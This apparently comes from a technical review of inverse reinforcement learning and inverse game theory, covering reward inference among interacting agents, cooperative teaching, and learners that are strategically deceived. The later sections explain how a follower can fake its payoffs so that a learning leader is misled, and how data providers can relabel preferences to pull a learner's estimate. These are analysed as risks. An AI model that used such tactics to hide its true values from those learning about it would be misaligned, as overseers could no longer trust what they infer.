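The other method first estimates the agents' policies from the record, without inferring their rewards. It then rates a set of rewards as more plausible the closer these policies are to being good responses to one another under those rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of closeness. The best-response gap is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. The stability gap, which takes less computation, compares each agent's policy with the noisy response that the model predicts.

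They tested the methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and 5 actions. Four simulated agents played in all four possible groups of three, for a total of 200 runs of 1,000 steps each. When a method used only one group, that group supplied all 200 runs. The table gives the average squared error in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
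|---|---|---|
| Policies first, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policies first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | Not tested | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two earlier multi-agent IRL methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to estimate altruism. Both used only one group, so the fairest comparison is with the other one-group results. With one group, the stability-gap method still does better than both, but by much less than with four. Using four groups instead of one reduced its error by a factor of about 15 in the altruism weights and about 7 in the intrinsic rewards.

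The direct method did surprisingly well with only one group, probably because the simulated agents played exactly the kind of equilibrium the method assumes, and because its prior ruled out many rewards that would have fitted equally well. It took about 6,200 seconds with four groups, compared with 384 for the stability-gap method, and it was less reliable in four-player games.

The values a learner infers depend heavily on its prior. In a preprint of the same paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) used a bell curve centred on zero as the prior on intrinsic rewards and varied its width. When the prior was almost flat, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. A very narrow prior also gave poor estimates. Inference was difficult both when the agents acted almost at random and when they made almost no mistakes, because a learner uses the frequency of mistakes to judge how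 strong a preference is.

#### Helping in a kitchen

The other test was a cooking game with 3,420 states, in which three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One chef's goal was to deliver soup, another's was to cook it, and the third's was to do both. All three were slightly spiteful or indifferent towards their partners, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0.

After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 runs, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner. The partner's reward was the inferred intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced, plus a new altruism weight times the other chef's inferred intrinsic reward. They varied this weight from −8 to 8 and compared the remaining chef's results with what that chef would have achieved beside a partner that knew the true rewards.

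| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

Using rewards learned from three pairs, the AI partner behaved almost as it would have with the true rewards, even at altruism weights far outside the range it had observed. When it used rewards learned by MAMQL instead, increasing its altruism weight didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes harmed it.

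This failure can affect Rossi's blended reward, which doesn't separate what the observed agent wants for itself from how it feels about others. If her learner's partner is spiteful, the inferred reward may include a bonus for the learner's own losses. A learner with a positive β would then work against its own interests. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid this by using only the other agent's intrinsic reward when helping it.

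However, both tests used simulated agents that fitted the model. Each agent had a fixed altruism weight, knew the others' rewards and played the assumed equilibrium. The results show that using several groups helps a lot under these conditions, but not how well the method would work with people, whose feelings towards a partner may change during a game. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it's unclear whether their measures of closeness capture human irrationality.

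### Acting without knowing which values are right

If several rewards still fit, the learner could look for a plan that does reasonably well under all of them. Suppose it has to choose between sharing and keeping on its partner's behalf, and the partner may value sharing at 1 and keeping at −1, or the other way round. Either choice could be 2 worse than the alternative. If the learner flips a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever reward is right.

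Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others showing that, if any reward is possible, no learner can guarantee losing less than half of the maximum possible loss across all policies and rewards.

The learner can do better once it has ruled out some rewards. We know that the agent that shared in both versions of our example likes sharing, but not whether it cares about the other player or resents them. A plan that increases this agent's own payoff and leaves the other player's unchanged is good for the agent in either case. A plan that increases only the other player's payoff helps the agent if it is altruistic and harms it if it is spiteful. The learner should therefore prefer the first plan until it has seen choices that reveal the agent's altruism weight.

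This kind of caution works because varied choices and partners can narrow down the possible rewards. It doesn't work against an agent that always picks what it likes least. A higher payoff could be what such an agent doesn't want, and no further observations could reveal this. The learner can only rule out this possibility by assumption, as maximum entropy IRL does by giving runs with higher rewards a higher probability.

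## Inferring values when the players respond to each other

Maximum entropy IRL models one agent and treats everything else, including the other players, as part of its environment. This can mislead a learner, because in a game each player's best choice depends on what the others do, which depends on their payoffs.

Suppose two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, B earns x. If both choose tails, B earns 1. If their choices differ, A earns 1 and B earns nothing. Over many rounds, A chooses heads a quarter of the time and B half the time.

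If this is a Nash equilibrium, we can work out x. B uses both actions, so both must have the same average payoff for B, or B would do better to drop the worse one. B's average payoff is x/4 from heads and 3/4 from tails, so x = 3.

We inferred B's payoff from A's behaviour. A seldom plays heads because B has the most to gain when A does. A's own payoffs affect only how often B plays heads. B plays heads half the time, which leaves A indifferent between heads and tails because A earns the same from either kind of mismatch.

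A learner that studied A alone would wrongly infer that A prefers tails. A plays tails three times as often as heads, so maximum entropy IRL would give tails an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10, although both actions earn A 0.5. If x rose from 3 to 9, A's equilibrium rate of heads would fall to one in ten, and the learner would conclude that A's preference for tails had doubled. B would still play heads half the time, even though its own prize had tripled.

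A more careful learner could study B and include A's rate of heads in the transition probabilities. This gives the correct value, x = 3. But the learner will still make bad predictions if it treats A's rate as fixed. With x = 9 and A still playing heads a quarter of the time, heads would earn B 2.25 and tails 0.75, so the learner would expect B to play heads in every round. It would miss that A would respond by playing heads less often.

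### Payoffs that fit an equilibrium

Inverse game theory is the search for payoffs that explain how several players behave together. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) defines an inverse game as a game without its payoffs, plus the players' observed strategies. A solution, called an inverse Nash equilibrium, is a set of payoffs that makes those strategies a Nash equilibrium.

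Constant payoffs always solve this problem, because no player can then gain by changing strategy. They are the multi-player version of the zero reward that fits any single agent's behaviour.

In the coin game, we avoided this by assuming that we knew all of B's payoffs except x. Without that assumption, we can infer from A's rate of heads only that B's gain from matching heads is three times its gain from matching tails. The gains could be 3 and 1, 0.3 and 0.1, or both zero. They could also be −3 and −1, in which case B wants the choices to differ. Watching more rounds would let us measure A's rate more precisely, but it wouldn't rule out any of these.

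Actions that nobody takes reveal even less. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, we can infer that neither would gain by cooperating with a defector, but not how much they would enjoy mutual cooperation.

Many methods add an assumption, such as maximum entropy, to select one solution. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play, called the feasible payoff set. Someone who later learns that the game is symmetric, for example, can narrow the set without repeating the inference. A learner trying to help B could also check a plan against every payoff in the set. In the coin game, this would stop it from helping B to match before it knew whether B wanted to match.

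#### How many rounds it takes

The learner counts how often each player used each action, then returns all the payoffs for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. A list of linear inequalities describes this set.

Barbara and colleagues measure the error as the largest distance from any point in the true or estimated set to the nearest point in the other set. They ask how many rounds the learner needs to keep this error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when each player has n actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

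If the players are at an exact equilibrium, the answer can be infinite. A player who never plays heads must find tails at least as good, while one who plays heads once in a million rounds must find the two equally good, since it would otherwise never play heads. The two players' records will usually look the same, even though their feasible sets are far apart.

One way to avoid this problem is to assume that every action a player uses has probability at least p. Another is to let the players be slightly wrong, so that each could gain up to a small amount, called the slack, by changing its strategy. A rare move then no longer implies that the player is exactly indifferent. The table gives the worst-case number of rounds needed, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

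| Assumption about the players | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | No finite number |
| Exact equilibrium, actions in use have probability at least p | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Approximate equilibrium, small ε | (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × slack) |

In the second row, the first term accounts for the rounds needed to find out which actions the players use. With p = 0.01, the learner needs about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest action at least once. The other term accounts for the rounds needed to measure the frequencies. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. In the third row, halving the slack doubles the number of rounds, so it takes more data to learn from players we assume are nearly perfect.

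Barbara and colleagues prove that every method needs at least this many rounds in the worst case, apart from the factors left out, and that the counting procedure achieves these rates. The results hold for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and for games in general.

In the coin game, if A plays heads in 25 of 100 rounds, a 95% interval for its true rate of heads runs from about 17% to 33%, which puts x between 2.0 and 5.1. After 10,000 rounds with the same proportion of heads, the interval for x narrows to about 2.9 to 3.1.

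### Demonstrators who fall short of equilibrium

Few people play complicated games at equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, assume only that the demonstrators play reasonably well. Their method for zero-sum games with many steps takes as input the transition probabilities and a record of states with both sides' actions.

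They tested it on a chasing game in which two predators pursue two prey on a 5 × 5 grid. The prey are never caught. The predators' reward is minus the distance from the harder-to-reach prey to its nearest predator, and the prey get the opposite reward. The game has 390,625 states, and each team has 25 joint actions.

For any candidate reward, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well against a flawed opponent as against a perfect one. This leads to a measure of how badly the demonstrators appear to have played, with both results counted in the predators' reward:

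gap = (equilibrium predators against recorded prey) − (recorded predators against equilibrium prey)

The method looks for a reward that makes this gap small. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train neural networks to play close to equilibrium under the current reward.
2. Take a recorded state, let one side make its recorded move, and let the equilibrium policies play on for 50 steps. Do the same for the other side, and adjust the reward to shrink the gap.

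A reward of zero would make the gap zero, so Wang and Klabjan add a penalty that keeps the rewards varied. The penalty also favours rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey rises, which gives the learner a large hint about the rewards it is trying to infer. They argue that the hint doesn't explain their results, because early in training, when the reward came mostly from the penalty, the prey settled in opposite corners instead of running away from the predators.

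The demonstrators were near-equilibrium policies in which each of the four players had a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of making a wrong move. The inferred reward correlated with the true one at 0.65 to 0.68. Wang and Klabjan then trained policies on the inferred reward and tested them against equilibrium opponents under the true reward. The table shows how much worse these policies did than equilibrium policies. The earlier Bayesian and decentralised methods assume perfect demonstrators.

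| Team and error rate | Wang and Klabjan | Bayesian | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, 5% | 11.8% | 24.1% | 197.0% |
| Predators, 10% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 100.0% |
| Predators, 20% | 13.3% | 68.5% | 200.1% |
| Prey, 5% | 4.4% | 33.5% | 38.9% |
| Prey, 10% | 6.9% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| Prey, 20% | 9.3% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Allowing for mistakes helped, although Wang and Klabjan had to modify both earlier methods to handle such a large game, which may have weakened them. A correlation of 0.65 also leaves more than half of the variation in the true reward unexplained, so good play is weak evidence that the method found the right values.

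The inferred rewards also became smaller as the demonstrators made more mistakes. This hardly affects the policies, but it would matter in a blended reward like Rossi's.

Wang and Klabjan prove that the search for an equilibrium can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't an equilibrium when the policies are stored in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or the search for the reward.

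In a zero-sum game, each player's rewards are the negative of its opponent's, so a player who sees its own rewards already knows its opponent's. The method is therefore more useful to an outside observer than to a player.

### Estimating rewards and rationality together

We can also allow for mistakes by assuming a quantal response equilibrium, the noisy equilibrium in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) use this equilibrium for zero-sum games. They measure noise by a temperature τ = 1/λ, which they assume is the same for both players.

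For any action i, the model gives

expected payoff of i − expected payoff of action 1 = τ × log(P(i) / P(action 1))

Suppose that A still plays heads 25% of the time in the coin game, but B now plays heads 60% of the time. Tails earns A 0.6 and heads earns it 0.4, so a perfect player would never choose heads. A's odds of playing tails are 3 to 1, which gives 0.2 = τ × ln 3, so τ ≈ 0.18. B's odds of playing heads are 3 to 2, so x/4 − 3/4 = 0.18 × ln 1.5, and x ≈ 3.3. This estimate assumes that A and B have the same temperature. If B's temperature were actually 1, the same moves would mean x ≈ 4.6.

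We could find τ in this example because we already knew A's payoffs. Virk and colleagues assume no known payoffs. They write the payoffs as weights θ on known features, and the equations above then determine only the ratio θ/τ. This is the same scale problem that λ causes for a single agent. To settle it, they assume that they know the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The method has four steps:

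1. Estimate each action's probability from its frequency in the record.
2. Write one equation for each action other than the first, for both players.
3. Find θ/τ by least squares, the weights that fit all the equations most closely.
4. Choose τ so that θ has the assumed length.

This gives a unique answer if the equations contain enough independent information to determine every weight and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. If every action also has a probability safely above zero, the errors in θ and τ shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds.

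Virk and colleagues tested this on random games with 10 actions per player and 5 features, using 10,000 rounds. The true temperature was 2 and the true θ had length 1. Their method had an average error of 0.124 in θ. A version that was given the temperature had an error of 0.140 with the true value, 0.503 with a value of 1, and 1.045 with a value of 4.

Almost all of the extra error comes from scale. For a θ of length 1, halving the temperature halves every weight, an error of 0.5, and doubling it gives an error of 1. But the new method had an equivalent advantage, since it knew the true length of θ. Assuming twice the true length would double its estimates of both τ and θ.

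The ratios between the weights can be inferred much more reliably. When Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times it, the error in the direction of θ stayed low. A learner can therefore infer that a player cares twice as much about one feature as another, but it still can't set β from these ratios.

They also extended the method to games with many steps by assuming that Q-values are a weighted sum of known features. In a game with eight states, the errors again shrank at about the expected rate, even when the learner had to estimate the transition probabilities from the same record.

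### Looking for a profitable deviation

Goktas and colleagues' method works for games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. It takes the observed strategies, a formula for the payoffs with unknown parameters θ, and a way to calculate those payoffs and their gradients. It assumes that the strategies are a Nash equilibrium under the true parameters.

They turn the inference into a contest. One side, the stabiliser, chooses θ to make the observed behaviour look rational. The other side, the destabiliser, chooses a new strategy for each player to show that the player could have done better. The stabiliser tries to minimise, and the destabiliser to maximise, the total

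sum over players of (payoff from the new strategy − payoff from the observed one)

where each player changes strategy while the others keep theirs. If the destabiliser can't raise the total above zero, the behaviour is an equilibrium under θ.

In our original coin game, A can't gain by changing its strategy. B's best alternative is to always play heads if x is above 3 and always play tails if x is below 3. Either change gains B |x − 3|/8. The stabiliser therefore chooses x = 3, which makes this gain zero.

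The algorithm moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the total, then moves the alternative strategies a small step in the direction that raises it. After many repetitions, it returns the average θ. The algorithm finds a solution to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if the payoffs are smooth, each player's payoff is a concave function of its own strategy, and the gains from changing strategy are convex functions of θ. Games with a finite number of actions can meet these conditions.

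This result is surprisingly good because finding a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is hard in general. Here the equilibrium is given, and checking whether anyone could gain by deviating is much easier. A similar guarantee holds for Markov games, but the bound on the number of steps grows with the tenth power of the inverse error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

Goktas and colleagues tested the method on 500 random economic games of each type. In the markets, buyers with limited budgets bought goods. "Tastes" refers to the parameters of the buyers' preferences. In the last two games, firms competed by choosing how much to produce (Cournot) or what price to charge (Bertrand).

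| Game | Unknown | True parameters found | Average gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, goods are substitutes | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Market, goods are substitutes | Budgets and tastes | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Market, goods wanted in fixed proportions | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Market, goods wanted in fixed proportions | Budgets and tastes | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Market, fixed share of budget for each good | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
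| Market, fixed share of budget for each good | Budgets and tastes | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Cournot | Firms' parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand | Firms' parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

In the second row, the inferred payoffs explained the buyers' behaviour almost perfectly but matched the true payoffs in only 12% of games. The method did best in the games with a unique equilibrium, shown in the last four rows.

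If the learner has only a sample of play, it must estimate the equilibrium along with the payoffs. Goktas and colleagues add to the total a second term that measures how far simulated play is from observed play. The guarantee is then weaker, because the algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

They used this version to forecast hourly electricity prices in Spain, and its mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard statistical method. According to the dates they give, 2018 is in both the training data and the test data for both methods, so both may look more accurate than they are. The test also can't show whether the inferred preferences were right, since nobody knows the consumers' true preferences.

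### When the equilibrium assumption fails

Our inference about x in the coin game assumes that B has a reason to play both actions. Suppose B hasn't noticed which action has the higher payoff and flips a coin each round. If A plays heads a quarter of the time out of habit, we would still infer x = 3, whatever B's real prize is. A quantal response model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that players make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more, and that they correctly anticipate each other's behaviour.

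Games with several equilibria cause a different problem. Suppose two friends each earn 2 if they meet in the park, 1 if they meet in a café, and nothing if they miss each other. Some pairs always meet in the park and others always in the café, and both habits are equilibria. If a learner pools the records of equal numbers of both kinds of pair, each player seems to choose each place half the time. The indifference condition then implies that the park and the café are equally good. The learner could notice its mistake by checking the joint moves, since these pairs never miss each other, while players who chose independently would do so half the time.

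Even if the learner infers the correct payoffs, it can't determine from them which equilibrium to play. It could infer that the park is worth 2 and the café 1, go to the park, and miss a friend who always goes to the café. Barbara and colleagues cite an argument by Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) that, without a further restriction such as a unique equilibrium, policies trained on inferred payoffs can do arbitrarily badly in the original game. Zero-sum games are safer because each player gets the same value in every equilibrium.

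#### Players who are still learning

The three methods also assume that the players' strategies stay the same while the learner records them. Suppose x is 9, so A's equilibrium rate of heads is 10%. In the first 500 rounds, A is still working out how to play and chooses heads half of the time, while B always plays heads. In the next 500 rounds, both play the equilibrium. A's overall rate of heads is 30%, so the learner would estimate x as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, instead of 9.

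Using only the later rounds would solve this, but the learner has to know when play has settled, and play may never settle. A learner that takes part in the game also changes its own strategy as it learns, which gives the other player a reason to keep adapting. Barbara and colleagues leave the case where players are still learning for future work.

A weaker assumption is that each player has no regret, meaning its average payoff is about as high as it would have got by always playing the best single action. Barbara and colleagues mention that Nekipelov and others (2015) used this assumption to estimate how much bidders in online advertising auctions valued what they were bidding for.

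We can apply it to the 1,000 rounds above. On average, both players choose heads in 27.5% of rounds and both choose tails in 22.5%, so B earns 0.275x + 0.225 per round. Always playing heads would have earned 0.3x, and always playing tails would have earned 0.7. B has no regret if x is between about 1.7 and 9. This range is wide, but it contains the true value, which we missed by assuming equilibrium.

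### When mistakes make inference easier

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The leader can try different strategies and see how the follower reacts, which a learner with only a fixed record can't do.

Suppose A announces that it will play heads with probability 1/2, and B's prize x is 3. A perfectly rational B then plays heads every time. A learns only that x is at least 1, however often it repeats the test. To find x, A has to vary the probability until B switches to tails, which happens at 1/4.

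If B chooses with Boltzmann noise, A can infer how much B prefers heads from how often B makes mistakes. With λ = 1, B plays heads about 73% of the time when A announces 1/2. If A knows λ, it can calculate x = 3 from that frequency. If A wrongly assumes λ is 2, it gets x = 2. A can correct this error by announcing a second probability, which gives it two equations for the two unknowns, x and λ.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a leader can learn a follower's payoffs more efficiently if the follower makes mistakes in this way than if it is perfectly rational. The paper's experiments on artificial games support this, and suggest that the method still works when followers' mistakes differ somewhat from the assumed noise model. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same noise model for followers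 who choose from a continuous range of actions.

Mistakes help only if they depend on what the follower stands to lose. A follower that chose completely at random would reveal nothing, and one that knew why the leader was testing it could choose its responses to mislead the leader.

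## When the observed agent knows it is being learned from

An observed agent that knows the learner will act on the record of its actions has to consider both what it gains from an action now and how that action will change what the learner does later. It has a reason to make its values obvious if it expects the learner to help it, and to fake them if it expects the learner to use the record against it.

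### Teaching a learner that wants to help

In the cooperative case, the learner and the observed agent share a reward, as the robot and the human do in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and parameters θ, which describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and has to learn more about it from the human's actions. Both get more reward if the robot knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even if nobody instructs them to.

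Games with a shared reward and private information are usually extremely hard to solve, since each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here θ is the only private information, so we can replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "go left if you want coffee and right if you want tea". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. Its number of hidden states is the number of ordinary states times the number of possible values of θ. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

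The problem can still be very hard. With 4 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator has over a million rules to choose from at each step. The solution also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan before the game starts.

#### Why acting as if alone is a poor lesson

Suppose a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

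A human who ignores the robot will make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. A robot that expects the human to act this way will make 90 of whichever item it saw the human make, or 50 of each if the human made one of each. Now suppose θ is 0.49.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
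| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 because the robot makes a better-informed choice. By the same calculation, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. So acting as if alone isn't the human's best reply, even to a robot that expects the human to act that way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a navigation task with simulated humans. The human steered for the first half of the game, and then the robot took over from a random position. Rewards were weighted sums of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a known point, and the robot inferred the weights with maximum entropy IRL. One simulated human simply maximised its own reward. The other chose its run to maximise

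reward of the run − η × (distance between the run's feature counts and those the robot would expect under the true θ)²

where η sets how much reward the human will give up in order to teach. In one example, the first human went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching human visited both places with high rewards.

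Across 500 random sets of weights, teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, the error in its estimated rewards, and the error in the behaviour it predicted from them (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). However, the simulated teacher knew how the robot would learn, which a real person might not.

The robot's loss was lowest when it assumed an intermediate value for the rationality parameter λ. With λ = 0, it treats the human's actions as random and learns nothing. With a very high λ, it expects perfect behaviour, and many values of θ predict the same run, so the human cannot signal which one is right.

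#### Reading actions as hints

The robot in that experiment still interpreted each run as if the human weren't teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) lets the robot expect to be taught. The human picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × Q), where Q is the team's long-run reward given θ and the robot's current belief. Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, so the human tends to teach when that benefit outweighs any reward lost by teaching. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief. The human's choice of action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions, so the method looks for a policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

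In one example, a human wants tomato soup, but the robot at first believes they want a salad with spinach. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe can't work out from this what they want. A robot that expects hints reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

With four possible recipes, the teams cooked the right one this often:

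| Human's rationality | Standard IRL | Teaching and hint-reading |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| λ = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| λ = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the human and the robot both change between the two columns, so the table can't separate their contributions. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the robot expected. If a real person who wanted salad paused, the robot could take the pause as a hint and start on soup. Fisac and colleagues point out that more than one convention can work. A human could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or, if both sides understood it that way, a red one. Two partners with different conventions would reliably misunderstand each other.

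### Misleading a learner that will use the record

In the leader-follower version of the coin game, A announces how often it will play heads, and B then responds. A earns 1 when their choices differ. B earns x = 3 if both play heads and 1 if both play tails. If A knows x, it should announce just over 25% heads, which is barely enough to make B play heads. Each then earns about 0.75.

Suppose A doesn't know x and tries to learn it by making different announcements and watching how B responds. B can respond as if x were lower. A will then think it has to play heads more often to keep B from switching to tails.

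| B acts as if x were | A settles on heads | A earns | B really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Just over 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Pretending lowers B's payoff while A is still learning. When A tries 40% heads, B has to play tails and earn 0.6, although heads would earn it 1.2. But once A has settled on 50%, B earns 0.75 more per round than it would have by being honest, so it recovers that loss in one round.

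Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, call this imitative deception, because the follower copies the behaviour of a player with different payoffs. A longer record doesn't help the leader. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) notes that a player that keeps up the act even after the learning phase is indistinguishable from an honest player of the type it imitates. Different values can produce the same behaviour, but here the observed agent chooses which wrong values the learner will infer.

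Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower who can fake any response can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its guaranteed payoff. This is the most the leader can secure against the worst possible responses. In the coin game, A can guarantee 0.5 by playing heads half the time, and B's best lie leaves A with exactly 0.5. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues also prove that a follower can compute its best fake payoffs in polynomial time.

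The observed agent can gain a lot by misrepresenting its values. In an example from Birmpas and colleagues, the follower chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is worth 1 only if the leader plays its second action. The leader gets 1 only when it plays its first action and the follower takes the risk, so it plays its second action just often enough to make the risk worthwhile for the follower. If the safe option is worth 0.01, an honest follower gets 0.01, but a follower that pretends the option is worth 0.99 gets 0.99.

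Deception can also help both players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, Gan and colleagues describe a follower who pretends to value mutual cooperation at 1. The leader then feels safe committing to cooperate, and both get −1. This works if the leader must commit to a single action. In their example, a leader who could randomise would do better by cooperating only half the time, which would leave the follower with −2, the same as under mutual defection.

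A learner that tries to help can also be manipulated. As we saw, Rossi's learner can mistake a partner's reliability for strong preferences. A partner that knew this could gain by acting more consistently than usual, because the learner would then overestimate how much the partner cared.

### Several people pulling on one learner

People have more reason to exaggerate when a learner combines several people's values. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies players who each send a report to a learner. The learner outputs a weighted sum of the reports, and each player wants that output to be as close as possible to their own target.

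They prove that if all the targets differ, then in any equilibrium where no player randomises, at most one player gives a report less extreme than the limit allows. If two players could both move their reports in any direction, each would keep adjusting until the output matched its own target, but the output can't match two different targets. If one player does give a less extreme report, the output matches that player's target.

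To test this on a learner that infers values from choices, Wu and colleagues simulated two players with targets of −0.1 and 0.3. Each player compared 10,000 pairs of numbers representing possible responses and tended to prefer the number closer to its target. The learner found the single target that best explained all 20,000 choices. The players took turns relabelling their pairs as if they had a different target, anywhere between −1 and 1.

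| Stage | Player 1 acts as if its target were | Player 2 acts as if its target were | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| Player 1 adjusts | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| Player 2 adjusts | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| Player 1 adjusts | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

After the last stage, neither player could do better by changing its labels. The estimate is closer to player 1's target than at the start, and further from player 2's. It moved by only 0.08 overall, partly because the two targets were at similar distances from zero. Players with targets of −0.9 and 0.05 should also end up at −1 and 1, and the learner would again settle near zero, although honest labels would average about −0.43. The learner could then no longer tell from the data how far from zero either target was.

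A player may even claim to be on the opposite side from its real position. If the targets were 0.1 and 0.3, the second player would act as if its target were 1, and the first would act as if its own were −0.8 to bring the average back to 0.1.

The players in the experiment could see each other's data, predict how the learner would respond and relabel everything freely. One person among thousands of data providers would have much less influence, and might not bother. An organised group that supplied a large share of the labels would be more like those players.

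### Acting before the other player's type is known

A learner often has to act before it knows whom it is playing against. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) consider a leader who meets a series of followers, each belonging to one of several known types. Before each round, the leader sees information that helps predict the follower's type, such as camera footage in a wildlife park. After the round, it learns the type. Its regret is the total it loses compared with a leader who knew every type in advance.

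For example, suppose three followers, each of a different type, arrive in an unknown order, and the leader earns 1 if its action matches the follower's type. A leader that guesses without randomising could be wrong twice. If it randomises equally among the types still possible, it loses 2/3 on average in the first round, 1/2 in the second and nothing in the third, for a total of 7/6.

The general algorithm works the same way. It keeps every rule for predicting types that fits the record so far. Each round, it chooses the strategy that minimizes the worst-case total of that round's loss and all future losses. Balcan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee.

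A learner doesn't always need to predict the type correctly. In one constructed game, a learner acting as leader may predict the wrong type any number of times, yet it can play perfectly from the beginning because the types that are hard to tell apart call for the same strategy. Similarly, a learner in the pot game that only wants money doesn't need to know whether kindness or habit makes its partner always pass.

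However, the leader must know how each type would respond and must learn the true type after every round. The followers also care only about the current round. A follower who expected to return could imitate another type, so the leader would learn from a false label.

### When both sides are still learning

The observed agent may also be unsure of its own values. For instance, a person using a recommender system is finding out what they like while the system tries to learn it from their clicks. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs like this, in which each side sees only its own noisy rewards. The average rewards in one of the paper's games are as follows, with the leader's first.

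| | Follower's action 1 | Follower's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's action 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| Leader's action 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

The follower should always choose action 1, but at first it tries both actions equally often. During this time, the leader averages 0.4 from its own action 1 and 0.45 from action 2. The follower's experiments have misled the leader, although no one has lied. If the leader now commits to action 2, both players will get 0.1 less in every later round than they could have had.

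Donahue and colleagues propose that the leader ignore the early rounds and start learning once the follower has mostly settled. LOLA instead tries to predict the other player's next adjustment.

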